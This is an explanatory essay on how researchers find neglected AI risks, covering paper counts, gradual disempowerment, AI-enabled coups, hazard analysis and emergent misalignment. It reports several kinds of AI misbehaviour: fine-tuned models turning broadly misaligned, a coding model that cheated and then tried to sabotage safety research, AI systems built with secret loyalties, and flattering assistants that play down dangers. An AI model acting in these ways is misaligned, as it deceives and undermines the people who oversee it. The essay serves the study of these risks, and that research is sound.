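The choice of conferences explains little of the gap between the two counts. Chalkidis and Søgaard left AAAI and the ethics conferences out of their main count, but even if AAAI had published no safety papers, removing it from the other count would raise that count's share only to 7.6%. Their total is about 1,500 papers larger than the other count's total for the conferences that both cover. At least half of those extra papers would have to be about safety to close the gap, which is very unlikely.

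The method of classification matters somewhat more. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched for words such as "safe", "threat" and "risk", so a paper could count as safety research just because its abstract mentioned a risk in passing. The other count removed such papers at its second stage, which lowered its share of safety papers by about 1.5 to 2 percentage points.

The definition of safety probably makes the biggest difference. Chalkidis and Søgaard include research on fairness, toxic language and false information, while Silva and Oduro put most work on social bias under ethics and much of the work on truthfulness under reliability. Adding Silva and Oduro's ethics papers to their safety papers gives 12.4%, almost the same as Chalkidis and Søgaard's count. The match is partly luck, because nearly a quarter of the ethics papers are about privacy or surveillance, which the keyword search didn't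 cover, and the combined figure falls to 10.6% without the ethics conferences.

A more direct way to explain a disagreement is to compare how two studies labelled the same papers. Silva and Oduro did this with 4,317 papers already classified in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025). At the first stage of their study, Silva and Oduro gave the same label to 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled ethics, but to only 27% of those labelled safety. They classified most of the other safety papers as reliability or general machine learning, because Roytburg and Miller had used a broader definition of safety that includes robustness, meaning how well a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs.

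Counting papers under at least two definitions is therefore a good idea. If a subject is rare under both, the gap is probably real. If it is rare under only one, the first thing to check is whether the missing papers were put in another category.

### What state policymakers mention

Many US states have set up committees to study AI and recommend policies. Migineishvili and colleagues read all 18 reports that such committees had published and recorded which of the repository's 24 categories each report mentioned, however briefly. They then compared the results with the share of the repository's own documents that mention each category. They describe these documents as research on human-computer interaction and related fields, though the repository also draws on AI ethics and the study of how to govern technology. Some of the contrasts are large:

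| Risk | Repository documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| AI working less well for some groups than for others | 17% | 50% |

With only 18 reports, each accounts for more than five percentage points, so the 5% for loss of agency represents a single report. The paper's text gives 13% for cyberattacks and weapons, but its table gives 16%. The table is probably right, because three reports out of 18 is just under 17% and no whole number of reports comes to 13%.

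The comparison also favours the repository, whose documents were included because they classify AI risks. The committees also had to cover jobs, schools, public services and the benefits of AI, sometimes in as few as five pages, so they would have mentioned fewer risks even if they had shared the researchers' concerns. Much of the 50% in the last row may come from the committees' frequent statements that biased data leads to unequal outcomes, which Migineishvili and colleagues counted under both discrimination and unequal performance.

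None of the state reports mentions AI systems that pursue their own goals, and this omission is harder to explain away. Nearly half of the repository's documents mention this risk, and even a passing mention in a state report would have counted. State officials may consider it a federal matter, or they may not have found it believable. Either way, the problem was much less legible to them than to people who study AI risks. Most of the reports date from 2023 to 2025, so committees writing today might well include it.

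### What safety researchers plan to work on

Conference papers show what researchers have finished, but a search for gaps should also cover work that is planned or in progress. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the website of the yearly survey Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, lists 13 problems that alignment research might need to solve and gives the number of research agendas that address each one. The problems come from a list that a researcher known as davidad published in August 2023. The page lists 29 agendas for the danger that an AI system will apply its goals wrongly in new situations, 26 for the danger that a superintelligent system will fool its human supervisors, and 24 for the difficulty of specifying human values. It lists six for corrigibility, three or fewer for each of four other problems, and none for one more.

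The one problem that no agenda in the review addresses is that any plan capable of preventing an AI catastrophe may be too complex for people to check. This may be a real gap, or the review may list relevant work under supervision, since research on helping people supervise more capable systems would also help them check complex plans. Some researchers also reject the idea that preventing a catastrophe will take one decisive plan, so they would see no problem to solve. Only three agendas address the danger that somebody else will deploy an unsafe superintelligence first, perhaps because the review covers technical research and much of the work on that danger is about policy. The number of agendas is also only a rough measure of effort, since an agenda could occupy one person or a large team.

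The review is a useful check on the conference counts, which can make a subject look more neglected than it is. Silva and Oduro found only 14 papers on scheming and deception in six years, but the review lists 26 agendas on systems that could fool their supervisors. Some of that work is probably among the 113 conference papers on supervising highly capable systems. More of it may never reach a conference because safety researchers often release recent work as preprints and blog posts (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*).

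### What counts leave out

Outsiders can't count research that companies don't publish. A search of conference papers, for example, would miss any unpublished OpenAI research on emotional reliance. Someone who finds a gap in the published work should ask people at the companies before concluding that nobody is studying the topic.

Counting papers also gives a careless paper the same weight as an excellent one. If very few of the 761 papers on interpretability would help anyone detect a dangerous system, that problem is more neglected than the total suggests. To find out, somebody has to read a sample and judge whether the papers make progress on the problem. A count can't establish that a rarely studied subject is important, either.

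The hardest gaps to find are subjects missing from the list used to sort papers. Silva and Oduro sorted papers into 39 subjects, none of which is mental health, addiction or deskilling, so their count could not have revealed the gap that Chalkidis and Søgaard found with a smaller and less careful one. Researchers can partly fix this by adding a category for papers that fit nowhere else and reading those papers by hand. This can uncover a subject that a few people study but the list omits, though not a problem that nobody has written about. Comparing several independent lists can give a rough idea of how many problems they all miss.

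### Whose harms count

Choosing a list also means deciding which harms belong on it. AI safety and AI ethics researchers have argued about this for years, and each group has a serious case.

Many safety researchers prioritize extinction and other irreversible disasters because these would affect everyone, including people who already suffer discrimination, and would leave nobody able to correct the mistake. Silva and Oduro, who disagree, quote two prominent people who hold this view. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in 2023 that other issues would cease to matter once everyone was dead. Geoffrey Hinton said the same year that AI systems replacing humans as the most intelligent beings would be a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Roytburg and Miller describe another objection to the ethics agenda, that engineers can't easily turn a call for justice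 or inclusion into a change to a model.

Ethics researchers start from harms that have already happened. They have documented face-analysis software that makes more errors on darker-skinned women, a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care, and language models that judge people by their dialect. They argue that harm depends on how institutions build and use a system, so tests of the model alone miss much of it. Many also make what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, that concern about speculative disasters takes money, talent and attention away from people AI is harming now.

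Silva and Oduro draw on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats one kind of person, the well-off white man, as if he stood for all of humanity. They argue that this is why people call a danger to him a catastrophe and call harm to Black people bias. They add that most developers' safety frameworks set no threshold for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover discriminatory harm.

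Both sides can agree that discrimination is wrong and that extinction would be terrible. They disagree about how likely extinction is, whether work done now can reduce that risk, and whether a severe harm to one group can count as a catastrophe. Counting papers can't settle these questions, but it can test some of the claims people make when they argue about them.

One such claim is that safety research ignores race. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race in their abstracts, and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this is partly because their definitions usually class research on social bias as ethics. They therefore also looked at how all 254 papers with a substantial focus on race, in either group, described the harm. Only three used the vocabulary of safety. This is good evidence that the two fields describe harm differently, but abstracts can't show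 why. The claim that safety researchers leave out racism because of their field's intellectual roots needs historical evidence.

The counts only weakly support the distraction argument. Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, so ethics research did not shrink overall as safety research grew. But at the machine learning and language conferences, the ethics share fell to 4.2% in 2025. Nobody knows how much ethics research there would have been without the growth in safety research, and conference papers are a poor measure of funding or political attention.

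AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined 3,555 papers, including safety preprints, and classed 95.4% as disengaged from the other field. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, which seems too strong, since a paper on a narrow technical fault may have no reason to discuss the other field. Only 32 papers openly attacked the other field's position, and ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to do so. These smaller figures are approximate because the language model's scores for the papers at first matched the researchers' own only moderately. The match improved after the researchers read the model's explanations and changed some of their scores.

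Some problems fall between safety research and ethics research. Silva and Oduro cite several papers that found that toxic-language filters and alignment training can harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These measures are meant to make AI systems safer, but the papers were published as ethics research, so the people who build the filters may never read them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that methods for involving affected people in design were almost entirely absent from safety research, even though both fields study how to learn what people value. To find such problems, researchers could list the methods each field uses, then look for harms from those methods that only the other field studies.

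## Finding problems by questioning assumptions

Reasoning can sometimes identify new problems, whereas counting papers can only show that a known problem gets little work. One method is to take an assumption nearly everybody makes about AI, suppose it is false, and work out what would follow. Anyone can try this, because it needs no laboratory or access to a company's data. It is also easy to do badly, because a mistake early in the argument can go unnoticed.

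### Suppose the known problem is solved

Much of the research on extreme AI risk is about systems that pursue the wrong aims. A useful exercise is to imagine that somebody has solved that problem and ask what could still go wrong:

1. Write down exactly what the solution achieves.
2. Choose something that goes tolerably well today, such as wages or elections, and ask what keeps it that way.
3. Check whether any of those causes depends on people being hard to replace, and suppose that AI removes it.
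4. Work out who gains from the change and what they would do next.
5. Look for anything that would slow the process or reverse it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reaches its conclusion in roughly this way, although it doesn't set out any steps. It assumes neither a sudden jump in AI abilities nor a plot by AI systems to take over. Economies, governments and cultures have never been able to run without people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this may do more to make them serve human interests than voting, lawmaking and consumer choice, the causes most people would name. This dependence on people is less visible, and it is hard to tell how much it matters because nobody has seen a society without it.

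People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so firms make those things. Wages have stayed at around 60% of US national income for over a century. If AI systems can do nearly all work more cheaply, firms will stop paying wages, and households will lose most of their say over what the economy produces. A firm that insists on checking its AI's decisions will be slower than a rival that doesn't. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would leave firms with fewer capable humans to hire even before AI can do those jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds a likely intermediate stage, in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. Such teams could win on speed even if their work reflected human values less well.

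Governments depend on people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives them reasons to educate the population and avoid enraging it, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less answerable to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used AI for policing and defence would need its citizens even less.

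The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep a harmful ideology going without depending on those communities.

A healthy government could rescue a failing economy, for instance by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that many such repairs shift the burden from one system to another. In the milder outcome they describe, people stay rich but lose influence. In the worst, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford to live.

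*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic means of restoring it. People delegate decisions all the time without being disempowered, because they can usually take the decisions back. But a country could keep its parliament and elections and still be disempowered under this definition.

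Parts of the argument were much older. Bostrom had written in 2002 about evolutionary pressures slowly eroding human values, and in 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a slow catastrophe in which AI pursues whatever people can measure. Kulveit and colleagues cite both, and their own contribution was mainly to notice that several systems relied on the same support, the need for people.

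### Would aligned AI prevent it?

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help people seize power, raised the most detailed objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that wages may vanish, but argues that the income will go to the people who own the AI companies, who can have AI invest it for them. Those owners will also pay for much of the culture that AI produces, and so influence it. The leaders of a few powerful states and companies could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. Davidson concludes that if alignment is solved, a small group of people will probably hold enormous power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either that outcome or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

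Defenders of the scenario reply that Davidson's owners may not be able to keep control and still compete. Suppose two groups of people and AI systems compete, and only the more powerful one survives. Group A's people tell their AI to make the group as powerful as possible. Group B's people say the same, but add that they must stay in charge. If that condition makes B any less powerful, A wins, and A's people are no longer in charge of A. A critic answered that B's AI could compete as hard as A's and let B's people decide afterwards what to do with the winnings, so staying in charge would hardly weaken B. Much of the dispute depends on how much staying in charge would weaken a group, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

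The two sides also mean different things by "aligned". In Davidson's picture the AI serves particular people. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems in a ministry or a corporation to serve the institution, whose interests can differ from those of the person nominally at its head. One comparison is with the British customs service, which began by collecting money that the monarch could spend and still collects it in the King's name, though the King now has almost no say in it. (A reader pointed out that English kings didn't lose their power quietly. One of them lost his head.)

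Even an AI that faithfully serves one person may not warn them. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a commenter proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that only satisfies people's preferences won't supply wisdom they lack. For example, if someone would rather not think about the distant future, their assistant won't bring it up.

Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the scenario and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models for customers. In his version, the AI systems don't seek power, but they aren't entirely truthful. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term dangers, and these customers adopt beliefs that justify handing over more decisions to AI. People who refuse to do so use less AI and fall behind. He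 doubts that this partial alignment would last, because companies would meanwhile have vast numbers of capable AI systems working on alignment.

Others have changed different assumptions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI system devoted to human welfare could bring about the same end without competition, because removing people's ability to overrule it barely lowers welfare as the system measures it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes things worse. People losing their jobs and influence usually organise, and governments respond to them, sometimes with violence, so a drift into disaster without serious opposition would be unlike much of history. This is a fair criticism of how the argument handles the fifth step, though resistance could fail, and AI may help governments suppress it.

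The exercise worked as a way of finding problems. Most people would lose their influence in Davidson's version too, so both versions involve a serious danger that aligning AI does not remove. But they call for different remedies. Limits on what any one person can order an AI to do would help against a small ruling group but do little against competition between institutions. Estimates of the danger also vary enormously. In 2024, Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction.

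When this method fails, it is typically because the first step is vague. For example, plenty can still go wrong if "solved" means that AI does what its developer wants, but almost nothing can, by definition, if it means that AI does what is best for humanity. People who haven't agreed on a definition can argue for a long time when they differ only in what they mean by the word.

### The same question applied to coups

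Davidson and two colleagues had identified a different danger in a similar way, by questioning the assumption that rulers need other people's cooperation. *AI-enabled coups* (2025) points out that today even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out orders, and any of them may refuse. But one person with enough capable AI systems might not need anyone's consent.

The summary from Forethought, the research organisation that published the report, lists three things that would make a coup more likely. A leader could have an AI workforce loyal only to him. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that others trust and use. Or a few people could have sole access to systems better than any human expert at strategy, weapons development or hacking. According to the report, heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt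 a coup, and even established democracies are at risk.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that solving alignment increases the danger from whoever controls an AI, because a fully aligned system will pursue its controllers' goals even if those goals are malicious. One reader of the coup report argued that attempting such a coup would also make things much easier for an AI with aims of its own, because anyone attempting it has to trust the AI with force and can hardly use other people to check on it.

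### Climb past the first conclusion

Bostrom's deliberation ladder, a chain of considerations that keep reversing a decision, can also serve as a search method. A researcher writes down a plan and its main justification, looks for the strongest consideration that would reverse the plan, accepts it for the moment, and repeats. Each reversal may point to a problem that the original plan ignored. One of Bostrom's ladders is about whether to fund nanotechnology, a proposed way to build materials and machines atom by atom. He takes several of its steps from the engineer Eric Drexler.

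| Consideration | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| It could bring better medicine, manufacturing and clean energy | Fund it |
| It could also produce new weapons of mass destruction | Don't fund it |
| Someone will develop it anyway, and irresponsible people would do it more dangerously | Fund it |
| Responsible people are already ahead, so more money only leaves less time to prepare | Don't fund it |
| Serious preparation starts only once a big project does, and a project that starts earlier takes longer | Fund it now |
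| Superintelligent AI could remove the dangers of nanotechnology, but not the reverse, so AI should come first | Oppose funding |
| Open opposition would alienate scientists whose help matters more than a small change in funding | Don't oppose it |

Bostrom notes that the same pattern may apply to other technologies with large benefits and dangers, and much of it applies to AI. The third row is the usual defence of a careful company that builds powerful systems, and the fourth is the usual reply. Dai's argument that solving visible safety problems may lead companies to release unsafe systems sooner is another step of this kind.

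Bostrom suggests that these reversals keep happening partly because nobody has experience of steering the distant future, whereas people who pursue ordinary goals, such as a healthy family, can learn from billions of others who have tried. The goal itself may also be unclear. And people may have only recently begun to use the ideas that reveal the considerations behind them, so they are still finding new ones.

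People most often misuse a ladder by stopping at a step they like. A long ladder is also fragile. If a conclusion needs seven considerations to hold, each with an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all seven are right is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. Bostrom compares the problem to chess, where a program can't calculate to the end of the game, so it searches some moves ahead and scores the position by simple signs, such as piece counts and king safety. His rough equivalent for humanity is to maximise the chance of an acceptable outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Someone using a ladder can therefore look for an action that seems reasonable at several of its steps. Preparing for the dangers of nanotechnology, for example, would be worthwhile in nearly every row of the table.

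### Widen the circle, follow the technology

In late 2016 effective altruists were discussing "Cause X", the philosopher William MacAskill's name for a moral catastrophe that hardly anyone yet recognises. Kerry Vaughan's *Three Heuristics for Finding Cause X* suggested trying to find one by asking which beings people leave out when they decide whose interests count, working out the good and bad consequences of a coming technology, and looking for crucial considerations.

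One of Vaughan's examples was the welfare of AI systems. If whatever makes an animal's suffering matter could also exist in a computer program, people may come to mistreat programs without realising it. In 2016 few people outside philosophy and effective altruism took this seriously. By 2025 Anthropic had a research programme on the subject and had given some of its models the ability to end abusive conversations. AI welfare remains a marginal concern, and nobody knows whether any AI system can suffer.

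Each of the three approaches brings out a different part of the problem:

- Widening the circle raises the basic question of whether an AI system can have interests at all, and what would count as evidence. A chatbot's own word is weak evidence, since it has learned from human writing about feelings.
- Following the technology shows how large the problem could become. A company can copy a program cheaply, so if one copy can suffer, millions could. Copying also makes political rights awkward, because whoever made the most copies might control the most votes.
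- Looking for crucial considerations reveals conflicts with other plans. Safety researchers deceive AI systems in tests, restrict them and shut them down, and some of this might be wrong if the systems have interests. On the other hand, rights for AI systems, such as a right to own property, could speed up human disempowerment. When a reader listed conditions that make gradual disempowerment less likely, one of the paper's authors replied that he expected the one about AI rights to be the most important and to break down first.

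Someone who cared only about AI welfare might campaign for AI property rights, while someone who cared only about human control might want to ban them. Each would probably miss the conflict without looking at both problems.

Vaughan drew these approaches from causes that had already won some support, such as the abolition of slavery and the protection of animals, which makes them look more reliable than they are. The moral circle has sometimes narrowed too. Many societies gave moral weight to ancestors or sacred places that most of their descendants now ignore. When these approaches fail, it is typically because widening the circle has no natural stopping point. After mammals, a searcher can propose insects, then simple programs, and can always claim that the next candidate is being ignored as unfairly as the last. Searchers still need some positive reason to think that a candidate found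 this way can be harmed.

### Assume failure and explain it

A premortem is a postmortem held in advance. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decision-making, popularised it for project teams, but one person can do it:

1. Describe the plan.
2. Imagine that it is a year or more later and the plan has failed badly.
3. Write down every reason for the failure that comes to mind.
4. Change the plan, or find out more, wherever a reason seems believable.

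Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, for example, OpenAI's staff could have held a premortem, in which they supposed that the company would have to withdraw the update within days and asked why. This would have given the testers who felt uneasy about the update a reason to say what might be wrong. Managers might still not have delayed the release.

In an experiment published in 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain events. People who were told that an outcome was certain gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, than people who were told that it might happen. Placing the event in the past made little difference by itself. Advocates often say the experiment found that premortems make people 30% better at correctly identifying why a plan will fail, but it did not measure whether people's reasons were correct.

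In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem by having people assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons or simply criticising it did. Lower confidence is useful if people were overconfident, but it doesn't show that they found the plan's real faults.

A premortem probably helps people think of more reasons a plan might fail, and doubt a plan they like. But those reasons come from what people already know. Product teams asked to imagine failure will tend to think of bad reviews, outages and lawsuits, because they have seen those before. To find overlooked problems, it may work better to assume success. Teams could imagine that their chatbot met every target and that millions of people used it daily for five years, but now wish they hadn't. Deskilling and dependence come to mind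 much more easily in that scenario.

### Borrow hazard analysis from engineering

Engineers search for hazards with methods that rely less on inspiration. One is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed for accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. An analyst lists the losses to prevent, diagrams who controls what and what information they get back, asks how each instruction could be unsafe, and works out what could cause that.

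Imagine a doctor's surgery that uses an AI model to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. A nurse reads the urgent ones first and corrects any wrong label she sees. The loss to prevent is harm to a patient from late treatment, and the main instruction is the label. STPA asks about four ways in which an instruction can be unsafe:

| Way the label could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The model doesn't mark a message about chest pain as urgent |
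| Given when it causes harm | It marks so many minor complaints as urgent that a serious one waits |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | It marks a message as urgent after the nurse has gone home |
| Lasts too long or stops too soon | A message stays routine after the patient writes again to say he is worse |

Most people would think of the first example without any method. The last step, explaining how the unsafe labels could come about, is more productive. Suppose the manager judges the model by how often the nurse corrects it. As the nurse comes to trust the model, she looks at fewer routine messages, so she makes fewer corrections. The model's score improves while more of its mistakes go unnoticed. Patients may also learn that the words "chest pain" get a quicker reply. Nothing has malfunctioned in either case, so a test of the model alone would find neither problem. A simple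 remedy for the first problem is to have someone read a random sample of routine messages every week.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a similar diagram for a much larger risk, gradual loss of control. The diagram runs from capable AI to its widespread use, then to people losing paid work, and finally to people who can't afford to survive. The paper concludes that much of the prevention would have to come late in the chain, in how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs. A chain this simple is easy to check, but each arrow stands for decades of politics, and the chain leaves out most of the feedback that Kulveit's group and Jedlička argue about.

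When hazard analysis fails, it is usually because the list of losses is incomplete. If the surgery lists only late treatment, the analysis will not reveal that some patients have stopped mentioning embarrassing symptoms because a machine reads their messages first. The method is a thorough way to find how the listed losses could happen, but people have to decide what to list by other means.

### What one person's long search found

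Dai says much of his intellectual work has been an attempt to make certain AI problems clearer to himself and others, so *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* gives some idea of what one persistent person can find. Several of its entries in effect question a comfortable assumption, though Dai doesn't say he found them this way.

| Problem on Dai's list | Assumption it questions |
|---|---|
| People's values may fail in unfamiliar situations | Only AI systems go wrong when conditions change |
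| Human morality often results from contests for status | People's moral views are a safe thing for AI to learn |
| AI may make it easier to coordinate, so that power concentrates | Better coordination is always good |
| Attack may be easier than defence | Developing defensive technology faster will keep people safe |
| Short pauses in AI development may be worth surprisingly little | The first months of delay are the most valuable |

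The last entry is the least obvious. Dai argues that AI could cause disaster in many separate ways. Suppose there are five independent problems, and people must solve all of them. If extra time raises the chance of solving each one from 50% to 60%, the chance of solving all five rises only from about 3% to 8%. If more time later raises each chance from 80% to 90%, the overall chance rises from about 33% to 59%. The same improvement on each problem adds far more to the overall chance near the end, so a pause that stops early misses most of the benefit. This could matter a great deal to anyone negotiating a pause, though it depends on the problems being separate and on steady progress during the delay.

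The list covers an impressive range of problems but gives no estimate of how likely or serious each one is. Dai wrote that seeing them all in one place made it hard not to feel some hopelessness about explaining everything to the people who need to know.

### The pull of interesting problems

Dai, who is unusually interested in philosophy, observes that many of the problems he raises are philosophical. Davidson studies seizures of power, and he thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either end in a few people holding power or depend on misaligned AI. Kulveit's research group studies how complex systems interact, and the danger he found lies in such interactions. Their interests may have shaped these conclusions, but that doesn't make the conclusions wrong, since people notice more in subjects they understand. People also spend longer on ideas they enjoy, though, so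 an important but dull problem, such as the nurse's correction rate, may never get anyone's attention.

A searcher can test how strong this pull is by writing down, before she starts, what sort of problem she would most enjoy discovering. If nearly everything she then finds is of that sort, she has probably searched too narrowly. She can also choose where to look without relying on her curiosity, for example by drawing categories at random from a list of risks and spending an hour on each, however tedious it seems. STPA helps in a similar way, because it requires the analyst to ask the same four questions about every instruction, including the boring ones.

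It also helps to give the same starting assumption to someone with a different background before telling them the answer. If you asked an accountant what could go wrong at the surgery, they might well start with how the manager measures the model's performance.

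## Finding problems by watching AI systems in use and in tests

People who watch what AI systems do sometimes find problems that reasoning alone would miss because nobody had imagined them, much as Patterson came across lead pollution while trying to date the Earth. They still have to look at the right records and take odd results seriously.

### An off-topic question

In 2024, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues were studying whether language models can describe habits picked up in training. In one experiment, described in Quanta Magazine (2025), they fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) to take risks. The examples never used words like "risk", yet the model afterwards described its own approach as "bold" and "risk-seeking". The group then fine-tuned a model on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained an unlabelled security flaw,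 to see whether the model could report that it wrote insecure code.

According to *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, an account by one co-author, an earlier attempt had failed because OpenAI's automated checks rejected the training data. The co-author cleaned up the data and tried again, as a low priority, while the group was adding experiments to a paper it had already submitted. While chatting with the trained model, the co-author asked how aligned it was with human values, and still doesn't know why, since the question had nothing to do with code. The model rated itself much lower than the original model had. A colleague suggested testing it with a dangerous request, which it refused. Then they asked for its "three thoughts about humans and AIs", and on one of the tries it gave a clearly misaligned answer.

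Betley and colleagues published the result in February 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. Training the model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made it behave badly on unrelated subjects, and it even expressed sympathy for Nazism. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training data explained that they wanted the flawed code for a computer security class, so the flaws alone can't have caused it.

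The co-author thinks the group was very lucky to find the effect. With 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, it is very weak, and they would probably have missed it. The final wording of the "three thoughts" question gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, and nobody asked it anywhere near 100 times.

AI safety experts in a pre-registered survey also failed to predict the result, according to Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026). This is a secondhand account on a small website, so it is better evidence that the result was unexpected than of how unexpected it was. A survey taken in advance is still useful, because many people find a surprising result obvious once they have heard it.

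### What later experiments found

Two months after publication, Evans reported in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), that the effect was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1 and persisted in models trained to reason at length. Other groups produced it by training models on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Anthropic trained a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks, and it too became broadly misaligned. When Anthropic used the model to help with safety research, it tried to sabotage the work, according to an 80,000 Hours interview with Evans.

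The effect doesn't appear consistently in every model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt to repeat the experiment on 12 models with public weights. Only two became misaligned consistently, and the effect was concentrated in the largest models. The cause is still in dispute. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the reported rates depend heavily on the required answer format.

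Li, Qirun Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is predictable. Before any harmful training, they measured how close each of 822 test questions was to the training examples in the model's internal representation. After training, the model gave more evil answers to the closer questions. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. They chose the layer of each network that gave the strongest correlation, so this figure probably overstates the relationship.

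Their method would help a researcher who already suspects that some training will do harm and wants to know which questions to worry about. It would not have helped in 2024, when nobody had a reason to score a code-writing model for evil. Routinely asking every newly trained model a fixed set of questions unrelated to its training takes less work and might have helped.

### How many runs it takes to see something rare

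At a rate of 5%, ten tries have only about a 40% chance of producing even one misaligned answer. If a behaviour occurs in a proportion *p* of runs, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs with a small probability *p* on each run, a tester needs roughly 3/*p* runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
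|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

By the same formula, a team that sees no misbehaviour in 1,000 runs can be fairly confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. For a chatbot that has ten million conversations a day, a rate just under that would mean nearly 30,000 bad ones.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that each has the same chance of showing the behaviour, that the tests resemble real use, and that somebody will recognise the behaviour when it appears. Each of these assumptions can be wrong. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) confirms that emergent misalignment varies a great deal from question to question, so someone who runs one question 30,000 times learns little about the others. If a behaviour appears only when users raise a subject that the testers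 never raise, no number of runs will reveal it. If reviewers notice the behaviour only half the time, they need about 60,000 runs.

False alarms add to the work. A behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10,000 runs should appear about three times in 30,000 runs. An automatic monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs would also produce about 30 false alarms, and somebody would have to read all the flagged runs to find the three real cases.

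### Sorting conversations without a list

Companies can see far more behaviour in real use than in any test, but nobody can read millions of conversations, and users would object if somebody did. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system for finding patterns in conversations with its chatbot Claude without deciding in advance what to look for. It works in four stages:

1. An AI model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other private details.
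2. Software groups the summaries that are similar in meaning.
3. A model gives each group a title and a description, and the system discards groups that come from too few people.
4. The system arranges the groups under broader headings, which analysts can browse.

Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy in a test on roughly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics. On real conversations, it exposed a network of accounts that were using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation looked like a violation, so a reviewer reading them one by one would probably have passed them all.

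Anthropic has since used Clio to track how people use Claude at work and, in 2025, to study emotional conversations. Of about 4.5 million conversations, it classed 2.9% as seeking emotional support, advice or company, and less than 0.5% as companionship or romantic roleplay. The search for spam was closer to real discovery than this study, which measured a concern somebody had already thought of.

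Clio's privacy rules make rare problems hard to see. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about 100 times in a million, and if those 100 were spread over many subjects, they might never form a group. The first summary can also leave out the problem. "The user discusses a theory of physics" could describe a student doing homework or a man whom a chatbot has convinced that he has disproved relativity. And because Clio treats each conversation separately, it can't track one person's decline over several months.

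### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, collects reports of harm that has happened or nearly happened. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story. Editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one already on file, then group related reports and label them. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents from the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. It is unclear how much of the increase came from more harm and how much from more use of AI or more interest from journalists.

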